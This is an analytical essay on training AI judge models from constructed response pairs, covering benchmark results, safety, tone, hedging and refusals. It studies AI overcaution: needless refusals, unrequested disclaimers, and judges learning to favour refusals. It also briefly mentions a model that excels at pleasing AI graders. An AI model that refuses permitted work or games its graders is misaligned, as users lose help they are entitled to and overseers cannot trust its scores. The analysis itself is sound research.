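The coding pairs were built the same way as the reasoning pairs, yet the judge trained on them did slightly worse than the seed on Chat Hard. Modifying the prompt isn't enough, perhaps because learning to spot code written for the wrong task doesn't help much in judging answers to ordinary questions. Training on HelpSteer2, a set of responses that people rated for quality, raised the Chat Hard score almost exactly as much as training on the reasoning pairs did, and further rounds brought it to 77.2. A judge can therefore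 get most of the improvement without modified prompts.

The resemblance matters more for the comparison with human labels. Wang and colleagues emphasise that their judge, the Self-Taught Evaluator, scored 88.3 and beat the one they trained on HelpSteer2's human ratings, which reached 87.0 after four rounds. The whole lead comes from Chat Hard, where the Self-Taught Evaluator scored 84.2 and the HelpSteer2 judge 77.2. On the other three categories, the HelpSteer2 judge averaged 90.3 and the Self-Taught Evaluator 89.7. The HelpSteer2 judge was about four points ahead on Reasoning, even though the constructed pairs came entirely from reasoning prompts. Combining the two kinds of data helped little. The best mixture scored 85.8 after one round, against 85.6 for HelpSteer2 alone.

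### Better on Safety without safety examples

The Safety scores are the strongest evidence that a judge can improve on a quality its pairs did not target. One round on reasoning prompts raised Safety by 15 points and one round on coding prompts raised it by 16, compared with 18 for pairs that people had labelled specifically for harmlessness. The reasoning prompts came from real users, and some may have touched on dangerous subjects, but that can't explain the 10-point gain from school mathematics.

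The weighted sum in the previous section doesn't predict this, because a weight on harmfulness shouldn't change when no pair differs in harmfulness. The most likely explanation is that the seed model already encoded a good deal of information about harmful requests that its judgments didn't reflect. In Lambert and colleagues' breakdown of the seed's Safety score, the model correctly preferred the real answer 97.2% of the time on harmless prompts with alarming words. On the four groups of prompts where refusing was right, it preferred the refusal only 45.6 to 67.9% of the time. Almost all of its mistakes came from choosing the response that complied.

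The wording of the judging prompt may have encouraged this. Its criterion is which assistant "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better", and a refusal, read literally, does neither. But the seed is a chat model that would refuse many of these requests, so it can presumably recognise them.

Training on mathematics or reasoning pairs could help the judge use the seed model's knowledge of harm. In both kinds of pair, the worse response is often a full and confident answer that fails on closer inspection. A judge that learns not to favor an answer for its confidence should be less likely to prefer one that complies with a harmful request, and the seed model's knowledge of harm can then determine the verdict. Practice in writing out reasons may also help by giving the judge more chances to mention the harm before it decides. Wang and colleagues didn't test either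 mechanism.

Another of their experiments suggests that the written judgments matter as well as the pairs. When the Mixtral model wrote both the responses and the judgments, the Safety score reached 85.7 after one round. When Llama, the seed model, judged Mixtral's responses instead, the score reached only 72.8. The judge might have learned some of Mixtral's criteria for safety from its judgments, but that can't fully explain the scores, because Safety also reached 85.0 when Llama wrote both.

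If this explanation is right, the Safety gain depends on the seed already fitting human preferences fairly well, as Wang and colleagues assume, because a model can't learn which requests are dangerous from pairs about arithmetic. Repeating the experiment with a seed that had no safety training would test the explanation.

Verdicts on tone or tact might improve in the same way, but most Safety pairs present a stark choice between a refusal and harmful text, which a seed's knowledge is more likely to settle than a choice between two slightly different tones. Wang and colleagues also give only one Safety figure for each judge, so we can't tell whether the judge became better at preferring refusals partly by preferring them too often.

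### Agreement with people on MT-Bench and HelpSteer2

MT-Bench tests whether a judge agrees with people about ordinary chat answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 80 questions, each with a follow-up, spread evenly over eight categories from writing to mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. The Self-Taught Evaluator agreed with these votes only 1.1 points more often than its seed, and after the fourth round it agreed slightly less often than the seed.

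The judge may have stalled because people's own disagreements left it little room to improve. Excluding ties, two voters agreed 81% of the time on the first question and 82% on the follow-up. The seed already scored 77.8, and GPT-4 scored 79.1 when Wang and colleagues tested it.

However, a judge can score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. Suppose 90% of people prefer one answer. Two people picked at random agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with 90% of them. If two people agree 81% of the time on average, the best possible judge would score between 81% and 89%. The figure is 81% if people split evenly on some pairs and agree completely on the rest, and 89% if every pair is equally contested. The seed therefore had between 3 and 12 points to gain. Zheng and colleagues reported 85% for GPT-4, but they left out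 verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the answers, so that figure isn't comparable with 79.1.

Wang and colleagues also excluded ties from the test because their judge always has to pick a winner. About a third of the comparisons between human voters involved at least one vote for a tie, and including these lowers agreement between people to 63% on the first question and 67% on the follow-up. The judge's 78.9 therefore doesn't measure how it handles pairs that people found equally good.

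The results by category show where the small gain came from.

| MT-Bench category | Seed model | Average of five rounds | Fifth round | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.8 | 79.2 | 81.8 | 82.9 |
| Reasoning | 78.8 | 81.6 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| Humanities | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Science and technology | 76.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 79.9 |
| Writing | 70.0 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| Roleplay | 78.8 | 78.0 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
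| Mathematics | 80.0 | 79.2 | 82.5 | 82.1 |
| Extraction | 85.1 | 80.8 | 83.8 | 80.7 |

After the fifth round, coding was up by 8 points, while writing and roleplay were down by 2 and 4. That is the pattern to expect if a judge learns correctness from constructed pairs but little about taste. But each category has only ten questions, and scores vary a lot between rounds. Mathematics rose from 73.3 in the fourth round to 82.5 in the fifth. Averaging the rounds removes some of this noise and leaves coding up by 5 points, with writing and roleplay almost unchanged. Extraction, which means pulling facts out of a text, doesn't fit the pattern. Its answers are usually right or wrong, yet its score fell by 4 points on average.

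GPT-4 did no better than the seed on writing, which would make sense if people disagree more about writing than about code. The choice of training prompts may also be a cause. Wang and colleagues found that their reasoning prompts had more logic and science than the full WildChat collection, and less about relationships and entertainment. They didn't train a judge on creative-writing prompts, so the flat writing score could come from the prompts, the way the pairs were built, or limited agreement among people.

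HelpSteer2 gives better evidence that training on constructed pairs can bring a judge closer to people's views. The judge's accuracy on HelpSteer2's held-out pairs rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and from 56.5% to 60.6% when it had to pick the right response in both orders. People had rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Wang and colleagues added the ratings together to decide which response was better. The gain could therefore come entirely from the judge getting better at assessing correctness.

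### Results for J1

J1 was also trained only on constructed pairs, most of them made with modified prompts. Whitehouse and colleagues tested it on newer benchmarks. One, PPE, has two parts. PPE Preference contains 10,200 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. PPE Correctness contains 12,700 pairs of answers to tasks that can be checked, such as mathematics and code. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores style, JudgeBench uses hard questions on knowledge and reasoning, and FollowBenchEval uses instructions with several constraints.

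The table compares J1 with its seed at two sizes. It also includes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate 800,000 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Whitehouse and colleagues treat this Llama model as starting from the same base as J1, but it was not trained as a judge.

| Test | 70B seed | 70B, reasoning training only | J1 70B | 8B seed | J1 8B |
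|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 65.9 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 56.4 | 60.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 65.7 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 54.7 | 59.2 |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 86.9 | 93.3 | 69.5 | 85.7 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 80.8 | 82.7 | 54.0 | 73.4 |
| JudgeBench | 48.6 | 46.0 | 60.0 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2 | 54.6 | 69.3 | 30.2 | 48.3 |

At the larger size, J1 gained 7.2 points on correctness and 0.4 on human preference, and the latter is within the sampling error for a test of this length. EvalPlanner, the earlier judge trained on the same pairs by a different method, shows the same split, scoring 70.2 on correctness and 65.6 on preference.

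Limited room for improvement may again be part of the reason. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored only 68.0 on preference. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because each Arena user votes on their own conversation and there is no second vote to compare. But a higher score than J1's was possible. A 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on 237,000 preference pairs, not all of them constructed, reached 68.3 on preference, though its correctness score of 66.7 was well below J1's. The comparison is rough because the reward model was built on a different model.

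The smaller J1 doesn't show this split. It gained 3.9 points on preference, nearly as much as the 4.5 it gained on correctness. Its seed was only slightly better than guessing at both, so any training that taught it to compare two responses carefully would probably have helped. Even after training, it agreed with users less often than the untrained 70B seed did.

The model given only reasoning training saw no constructed pairs, yet it achieved three-quarters of J1's improvement on PPE Correctness and most of its improvement on RM-Bench. Much of what J1 learned there may therefore be the habit of thinking longer before giving a verdict. The same model improved little on RewardBench or FollowBenchEval, where a response often fails by not doing what the prompt asked. Modified-prompt pairs teach a judge to spot this failure, and J1 gained 8 and 17 points on those tests, respectively. Whitehouse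 and colleagues chose which version of J1 to keep by its RewardBench score, which will have inflated that gain slightly. Within RewardBench, they report that J1 beats DeepSeek-R1 on Chat Hard and Safety but not on Reasoning.

J1's preference score could also have stayed flat because training rewarded only the final verdict. Hong and colleagues argue that such a reward gives a judge little guidance on which criteria to apply, and their judges scored 2 to 9 points higher on subjective categories when they learned from annotators' written reasons. This evidence is indirect because both kinds of judge they compared learned from human-labelled pairs.

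### A retest in 2026

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the Self-Taught Evaluator with Llama-3.3-70B, a general chat model, on newer benchmarks. The judge was clearly ahead on RewardBench, at 90.5 against 84.5. The two were almost level on the other three tests: 63.1 each on JudgeBench, 74.6 against 73.6 on RM-Bench, and 41.7 each on PPE. (Every model scored below 47 on this version of PPE, presumably because it counts ties as a third possible verdict.) Llama-3.3-70B is newer than the judge's seed, so the judge may have improved on that seed even where the two scores are level. But its only clear lead is on the benchmark that most resembles its training pairs.

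Qian and colleagues trained their own 14-billion-parameter judge on about 8,500 written discussions of Chatbot Arena pairs, keeping only discussions whose verdict matched the human vote. The judge scored 45.6 on PPE, about 4 points above the much larger Self-Taught Evaluator. PPE's preference votes also come from Chatbot Arena, so this judge too did well on a test that resembles its training data, although people supplied its training labels.

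## Tone and caution

An answer can be too cold or too effusive, and it can contain too few warnings or too many, but it can't be too correct. The best tone and level of caution depend on who is asking and what they need, so a developer can't tell which response is worse just from how a pair was made. The evidence on how judges handle tone and caution is indirect, because researchers have mostly tested general chat models prompted to act as judges, not judges trained on constructed pairs.

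### The best amount of caution

Let c be the amount of caution in a response, from 0 for a full answer without warnings to 1 for a flat refusal. Let c* be the best amount for the request, perhaps 0.1 for a question about sharpening kitchen knives and 0.9 for one about making a nerve agent. A simple formula for quality is then

q = −(c − c*)²

which is zero at the best amount and falls on both sides of it. Suppose a developer makes the worse response by removing an amount d of caution from a good one. Quality changes by 2d(c − c*) − d², so the response gets worse only if c was below c* + d/2. If the original was over-cautious by more than half of what the developer removed, the response labelled "worse" is the better one.

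The developer could avoid this by using only requests that clearly call for caution. Say c* is 0.9 for all of them, the better response has c = 0.9, and the worse one complies after a token warning and has c = 0.3. If the judge's score is a single weight times the amount of caution, wc, every training step raises w, because the better response in every pair has 0.6 more caution. When w reaches 5, the judge gives the training labels a probability of 95%. Suppose it then compares two responses to the knife question, a plain answer with c = 0.1 and a refusal with c = 1. By the formula, the answer has a quality of 0 and the refusal −0.81. The judge scores the answer 0.5 and the refusal 5, so it prefers the needless refusal with a probability of 99%.

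A more flexible judge would make the same mistake. A second weight, on c², would let its score rise with caution and then fall, but training on these pairs would increase that weight too, because the better response always has the higher c² (0.81 against 0.09). No pair shows too much caution, so the judge wouldn't learn to lower the score for it. Geng and colleagues trained their chat model on similarly one-sided pairs, and it learned to turn nearly every word into a heading.

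### Warm and curt versions

A generator can easily write both sides of a pair about tone. When asked how to delete a folder permanently, it can list the steps alone or put a few kind sentences before them. The kind sentences improve the answer if the user has mentioned that the folder holds a late husband's voice messages, but they are out of place and delay the steps if the user is a programmer clearing out old build files. The instruction "rewrite this without the warmth" therefore makes the answer worse in the first case and better in the second.

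The developer could have a model sort the prompts first and label the warm version as better only for users in distress. The labels then depend on how that model classifies each user, so the judge learns to reproduce its judgments about tone. Sorting is easy for the widow and the programmer but harder for someone who asks a technical question and mentions in passing that they haven't slept for two days.

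This would matter less if seed models already had a good sense of tone, and several recent comparisons with human ratings are encouraging. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowdworkers and chat models rate 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. They used four rating schemes with 21 questions in all. Their measure of agreement, κ (kappa), is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The median κ was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crowdworkers were less reliable than the models.

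The experts agreed most on questions that can be answered directly from the text. Their median κ was 0.77 for how much practical advice a reply contained, but only 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. Gemini mostly agreed with the experts on the same questions where they agreed with each other. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reports a similar pattern for therapy conversations, where a model and trained students agreed least on emotional reactions and reflection, and the students also agreed least with each other on these.

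Models also do fairly well at choosing between whole conversations. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people's preferences and a model judge's comparisons ranked 150 supportive conversations similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But people and the judge agreed more often when the judge's scores were further apart, so the correlation is weaker evidence about pairs that differ only slightly. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two model judges agreed with expert ratings of emotional support at κ values of 0.63 to 0.72. Each expert rating was the average of two people's scores, which removes some noise and makes agreement easier.

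In *EmplifAI* (2026), a set of Japanese conversations about medical worries, a Gemini judge's scores correlated with crowdworkers' scores for most of the models that wrote the dialogues, but not for GPT. People rated GPT's dialogues well above those of another model, Swallow (4.03 against 3.16 for general empathy), so the judge's scores may not have tracked theirs where the replies were already good.

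All these studies are limited in what they show about the best amount of warmth. Someone in each conversation was looking for support or had a personal difficulty, so a warmer reply was usually better. A judge that always preferred the warmer reply would have done well on many of the comparisons, but it would choose the wrong reply for the programmer with the build files. The rating schemes also tend to measure how much of something a reply contains, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions, rather than whether the amount was right.

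*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can answer one of these two questions much better than the other. The paper classifies how 16 models refuse harmful requests, using GPT-5.5 as the judge. On 77 refusals that people had also coded, the judge agreed closely with them on whether a refusal contained an apology or an expression of empathy (κ of about 0.93 for each). It agreed less on whether a refusal implied that the user should have asked for something morally better (κ = 0.585). A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 6 of the 20 refusals that people had put in that category.

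Some of the refusals that counted as empathetic weren't kind. When a user asked how to injure someone with a knife, one model urged the user to see a mental health professional about any thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues point out that this kind of concern treats the user as ill and can feel like condemnation. About 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm criticised the request on moral grounds, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude. A judge can reliably detect sympathy without being able to assess whether it will help the reader.

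### Agreement on the refusal but not on its tone

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, asked a judge, Qwen 3.5 397B, to rate how well a refusal addressed someone who might be in crisis. They had written a system prompt instructing a model to refuse warmly, suggest a coping step based on psychological practice, name a helpline and end hopefully. To check the judge, they had a doctoral student in psychology and a student of business informatics rate the same 50 replies. A chat model had written half of the replies with this prompt and half with a generic one.

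| Criterion | Scale | Agreement between the two raters (κ) | How far the judge scored above each rater, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | yes or no | 0.85 | not reported |
| Points to outside help | yes or no | 0.89 | not reported |
| Relevance to the user's situation | 1 to 5 | 0.29 | 0.18 and 0.28 points |
| Psychological grounding | 1 to 5 | 0.20 | 0.56 and 0.94 points |

A reply has psychological grounding if it uses a recognisable strategy, such as acknowledging the person's feelings or calming the situation. Part of the drop in agreement comes from the longer scale, since this version of κ treats a 4 and a 5 as disagreeing just as much as a 1 and a 5. The scale doesn't explain why the judge was more generous than both raters. The gap was wider for the psychology student, who gave very low marks to some short refusals that the judge rated highly. Those refusals consisted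 mainly of a safety statement and a list of helplines.

Barmina and colleagues suggest that the judge allowed for how little the users had written, while the raters assessed the replies against psychological theory in general. They leave open which standard is better. Either way, a developer who used this judge to filter or label pairs about tone would reward replies that one of the two raters considered poor.

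Most of the disagreement was about middling replies. The judge's marks for grounding differed from the informatics student's by 0.26 points on average when the student gave the top or bottom mark, and by 1.26 points when the student gave a mark from 2 to 4. These are rough figures from 50 replies, but they fit the idea that a judge can recognise a blunt refusal and a very supportive one but cannot place the replies between them.

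Barmina and colleagues also fine-tuned a chat model on about 7,000 prompts, basing all the answers on 14 handwritten replies. The tuned model refused and named a source of help almost every time, but its average relevance score fell from 3.90 to 3.37. It treated some factual or harmless questions as crises and sometimes mistook a victim for a perpetrator. The model learned by imitation rather than from pairs, but a judge might pick up the same habit from pairs in which the reply with the sympathetic opening and the helpline always wins.

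### Hedged answers

Caution can be a hedge, a warning or a refusal. How much an answer should hedge depends on how likely it is to be wrong. "I'm not sure, but" is misleading when the model reliably answers that question correctly, though it is honest before a guess.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee et al., 2024) tested how judges of that time reacted to such phrases. Lee and colleagues added expressions of confidence or doubt to answers to factual questions, then had each judge check the answers against a reference. The additions left the facts unchanged, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. The table shows how many of GPT-4's correct answers each judge accepted.

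| Judge | Plain answers accepted | Hedged answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4-turbo was the only judge not biased against hedged answers. Hedging barely affected human raters, who, on a sample of 100 answers, were right 87.3% of the time when the answers were plain and 87.0% when they were hedged.

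Llama-3-70B looks fairly robust in the table, where it could consult a reference answer. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues had it compare a stronger and a weaker GPT model's responses to instructions. The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons when neither hedged, but only 22.8% when its responses contained hedges. Without a reference answer, the judge may rely more on how confident a response sounds, although the two experiments also used different tasks.

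Llama-3-70B was also the Self-Taught Evaluator's seed model. The two responses in each of its training pairs probably hedged about equally, since the same generator wrote both. If so, the pairs provided no signal to correct the seed model's bias against hedging. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

Newer judges may be better, since Lee and colleagues found that hedges generally affected larger models less. But the problem persisted in March 2026, when *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve biases, including one toward assertive wording. Even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of the twelve, though that model is well behind the current ones.

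Hedging is probably the easiest part of caution to build into response pairs, because a developer who knows the correct answer has some idea of whether a hedge was appropriate. Hedging makes a wrong answer better and usually makes a right one worse, except when the model was right by luck and should have said it was guessing.

### Judges and users on refusals

Judges and users disagree sharply about refusals on moral grounds. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 pairs of responses that Chatbot Arena users had compared. A classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite harm or impropriety, from technical ones, in which the model lacks some ability or information.

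| Type of refusal | Outcome | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Win / loss / tie | 8% / 51% / 41% | 31% / 50% / 19% | 27% / 58% / 15% |
| Ethical | Wins, leaving out ties | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical | Win / loss / tie | 16% / 46% / 39% | 27% / 59% / 14% | 24% / 66% / 9% |
| Technical | Wins, leaving out ties | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The win rates alone, 8% against 31%, exaggerate the difference. Users called many more ties than the judges did, for both ordinary answers and refusals, and GPT-4o rejected ethical refusals about as often as users did. The rows that leave out ties, calculated from Pasch's figures, give a fairer comparison, and they still show a large gap for ethical refusals but hardly any for technical ones. Pasch reached the same result after adjusting for length and for whether the other response was also a refusal. An ethical refusal lowered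 a response's chance of winning by 32 points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama.

Pasch suspects that safety training taught the judges to favour refusals, but the data can't show the cause. The same Llama model, which was the seed for the Self-Taught Evaluator, had the opposite fault on RewardBench, where it often preferred an answer to a harmful request over a refusal. The two results are compatible because the prompts differ, and a model can favour refusals of borderline requests more than Arena users do while still preferring answers to dangerous ones. Training on constructed pairs greatly improved the model's Safety score, but that improvement doesn't show whether its verdicts on borderline requests moved toward users' views or away from them.

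Pasch doesn't claim that the users are right, and there are good reasons not to use their satisfaction as the standard. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Explaining infrequent refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, which was still low. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that people liked full compliance best even when the researchers had given them a malicious reason for asking. A judge that copied these preferences would reward made-up answers and compliance with harmful requests.

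Unnecessary refusals can drive users away. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated this effect from logs of real conversations by comparing nearly identical risky prompts that the same model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six, the effect was too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Users who left may have been denied a useful answer or a dangerous one, so these figures don't show when a refusal is justified. People also disagree about when a model should refuse, so some of these response pairs have no single correct label.

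### Warnings

Pasch found no comparable gap between judges and users over disclaimers, which add a caveat but still answer at least part of the question. Disclaimers are a separate problem from refusals, because a model that rarely refuses can still warn too much. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested models on translating and summarising Swiss court rulings, many of which describe sexual offences. Gemma 4 refused at most 0.2% of the time but added disclaimers to 26.5% of its translations. A court clerk who works with such rulings every day is better off without any warnings, though a member of the public who came across the same passage might appreciate one.

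Even detecting a disclaimer is harder than detecting a refusal. Wuhrmann and colleagues' three model judges agreed almost perfectly on refusals (κ of about 0.98) and somewhat less on disclaimers (0.75 to 0.80). The researchers also tried to measure whether a model had toned down the content, but dropped the measure because the judges couldn't score it consistently.

Some judges have also mistaken signs of caution or danger for actual caution or danger. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a prompt in Telugu that asked how to run a fake advertising campaign using a spokesperson's likeness without permission. One model gave step-by-step instructions and ended with a short section on ethics. The judge accepted the response and cited the ethics section as a reason. Conversely, *OR-Bench* (2024) reports that models screening prompts for danger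 could flag a question about which methods of stock trading are illegal because it contained the word "illegal".

A judge can easily learn both mistakes from constructed pairs. If the better response in each pair ends with a note on ethics and the worse one doesn't, the judge can label every pair correctly by looking for the note, without reading the procedure above it.

### Pairs built in both directions

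A developer can reply that the problem is one-sided data, and that the training pairs can include both harmful requests, where the refusal is labeled better, and harmless requests that merely sound alarming, where the answer is labeled better. A judge that always prefers caution would get the second kind wrong, so it has to use the request to get both right.

The material for this already exists. XSTest, which measures needless refusals, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. RewardBench's Safety pairs include both kinds. The developer may not have to ask for the two versions. Wuhrmann and colleagues sent each prompt to a model three times and attributed 27% of the variation in its refusals and disclaimers to chance. Sampling one model repeatedly can therefore produce both a refusal and an answer to the same prompt, without the style differences that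 come from using two models.

Results from chat models show why both directions matter. When Barmina and colleagues gave a chat model their supportive system prompt, it refused 78.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, up from 59.0%, but its refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 13.2% to 24.0%. The fine-tuned version refused only 3.6% of the safe prompts and 17.0% of the unsafe ones. Either change could look like an improvement if only safe or only unsafe prompts were tested. The proportion of safety examples also matters, since Wuhrmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which too many of them made a chat model refuse harmless requests.

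Two-sided pairs settle the clear cases but provide little information about requests in between. The quality formula expands to −c² + 2cc* − c*². The last term is the same for every response to a given request, so it cancels in any comparison between them. A judge therefore needs the right weights on c² and on the product cc*, which makes the value of caution depend on the request. If the judge's score is ac² + bcc*, the formula corresponds to a = −1 and b = 2.

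Suppose the training pairs each contain a refusal (c = 1) and a full answer (c = 0). For harmful requests with c* = 1, the refusal must score higher, which requires a + b > 0. For harmless requests with c* = 0, the answer must score higher, which requires a < 0. The three judges in the table below meet both conditions, so they label every training pair correctly. The table shows their scores for a request with c* = 0.5, perhaps a question about picking locks, where the best response explains the principle but omits detailed instructions.

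| Weights (a, b) | Full answer (c = 0) | Partial answer (c = 0.5) | Refusal (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1.2) | 0 | 0.05 | −0.4 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (−1, 3.5) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The first judge hardly distinguishes the partial answer from the full one, and the third rates the refusal highest. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair and weights that start at zero, long training would move the weights toward the balance in the second row, which is correct. This result depends on the example's simplifying assumptions that both kinds of error are equally bad and that the judge has exactly the features it needs. A real judge starts with its seed model's biases and has many more ways to fit the two extremes.

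Adding partial answers to the same harmful and harmless requests helps only a little. The judge now has to score a refusal of a harmful request above a partial answer as well as a full one, which requires b to be more than 1.5 times the size of a. This rules out the first judge but not the third. To rule out the third, the developer needs pairs about requests that fall between harmful and harmless, and must first decide how cautious the best response to each should be.

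Language models can write responses with different degrees of caution, so writing them isn't the obstacle. Zheng, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o write five responses to each query: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of related help, a partial answer and full compliance. They collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people. Among the four responses short of full compliance, people liked the partial answer best, and it reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The chat models in the study seldom gave partial answers, and six reward models undervalued them. A lack of training labels for responses between refusal and full compliance could explain the reward models' scores, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

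These ratings don't supply the missing labels either. Zheng, Hu and colleagues defined a partial answer as one that seems cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". People may like such an answer because they don't notice what is missing, and a careful judge could reasonably mark it down for hiding the omission. The best amount of caution may also depend on information that isn't in the prompt, such as the user's motive. One query in the study asked for classic jokes. The researchers gave some participants the motive of compiling a light-hearted book and others the motive of finding jokes to use against particular groups, but the prompt a judge sees is the same in both cases.

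Tone has the same gap between the clear cases. Pairs about the widow and the programmer could teach a judge to prefer warmth for the first and brevity for the second without teaching it how much sympathy to offer the user who hasn't slept. The usual safety tests wouldn't reveal the gap for caution, because XSTest and RewardBench's Safety pairs also concentrate on requests that clearly should be answered or clearly should be refused. The third judge in the table could pass both tests and still prefer a refusal to a sensible explanation of how locks work.

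## Subtle helpfulness and expert judgement

Some of the most useful things an answer can do leave no visible fault when they are missing. A tenant asks for help wording a letter that gives a month's notice, and mentions that the lease runs until June. The better answer warns that leaving early may mean paying rent until June anyway, but a polite, correct letter looks complete without that warning. Someone who asks for a marathon training plan may need to be asked about old injuries first. A cook who has run out of eggs wants one substitute that works in this cake, which is harder to find in a list of nine. A shop owner choosing between two booking systems wants a recommendation that will still look right in two years, which nobody can check when it is given.

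Constructed pairs are poorly suited to teaching judges to recognize subtle helpfulness. The generator may never write a subtly helpful response, and when it does, the way the pair was made may not show which response is more helpful. Most of the evidence is indirect, since it comes from people's preferences and from general chat models asked to judge, not from judges trained on constructed pairs.

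### What the generator never writes

A developer can build a pair about the lease by taking an answer that warns about it and having a model corrupt that answer. The instruction "Delete the warning about the lease" works for one prompt, but twenty thousand prompts need a general instruction, such as "remove any useful point the user did not ask for". The model must then work out which points are useful. If it deletes a digression instead, the response labelled "worse" is the better one.

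If the generator always writes the plain letter, without the point about the lease, there is nothing to delete. Both responses then lack that point, so training on the pair leaves the judge rating such points as the seed model did.

A generator that rarely makes the helpful point still provides some training signal, unlike one that never does. Suppose a stronger model spots the hidden problem in 6% of its answers and a weaker one in 2%. Out of 10,000 pairs, there would be about 588 in which only the stronger model's answer spots it and 188 in which only the weaker model's does. Spotting the problem is therefore associated with the stronger model's answer, and more pairs strengthen that evidence. But the two models also differ in more obvious faults and in style. If those differences already let the judge predict nearly every label, the training updates shrink and the judge learns little about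 hidden problems.

Weak-model sampling can teach a judge to penalize leaving things out, since the "better" response in *Olmo 3*'s unfiltered pairs was often much longer. Human ratings can have the opposite effect. When Wang and colleagues turned HelpSteer2's ratings into labels for comparison, they used a recommended formula that adds 0.8 times the correctness score and subtracts 0.4 times the verbosity score.

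Asking before answering poses a further problem because its value depends on a reply that the pair doesn't contain. Suppose the most likely reading of a request is right with probability m, an answer to the wrong reading is worth nothing, and one more exchange reduces a good answer's value by a fraction k. Answering at once is worth m on average and asking first is worth 1 − k, so asking is better when k is less than 1 − m. If k is 0.1, the runner should get a question when the obvious plan has a 60% chance of being suitable, and a plan when the chance is 95%. A developer who always labels the question as better, or always labels the plan as better, will be wrong in one of these cases.

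A stronger generator would write more of the missing help, but a model that can solve hard problems isn't necessarily stronger in this way. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but if it is right, a developer who used Astra to generate pairs and another model to filter them could get pairs that look excellent and still lack this kind of help.

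### Helpfulness that resists written rules

Corrupting an answer also requires someone to name what makes it helpful. Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) tested how well preferences can be put into words in *Towards Spec Learning*. They had a language model read 20 preference pairs and write principles that explained the choices. A judge then tried to pick the preferred response in new pairs, first without the principles and then by counting how many principles each response satisfied.

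| Type of pair | Judge alone | Judge counting principles |
|---|---|---|
| Code with and without transplanted bugs | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Therapy responses rated on clinical features | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Admitting ignorance or repeating a misconception | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| Secure and vulnerable code | 45.0% | 66.7% |

The transplanted bugs are the closest thing here to corruption, and the judge found almost all of them. It did much worse on ordinary answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, where the principles didn't help. They helped most with security flaws, which the judge missed on its own but which a written rule can describe. (The row on misconceptions covers only 44 pairs, so its drop of two pairs means nothing.)

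General helpfulness was the hardest quality to capture in written principles. On a set of human preferences over varied requests, the principles scored 0.55, barely above chance, while a model tuned directly on preference pairs scored 0.70. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that preferences over such mixed tasks don't fit into one set of rules. People's choices evidently contained something learnable that the written principles left out, and a developer who builds pairs from written instructions would probably leave it out too.

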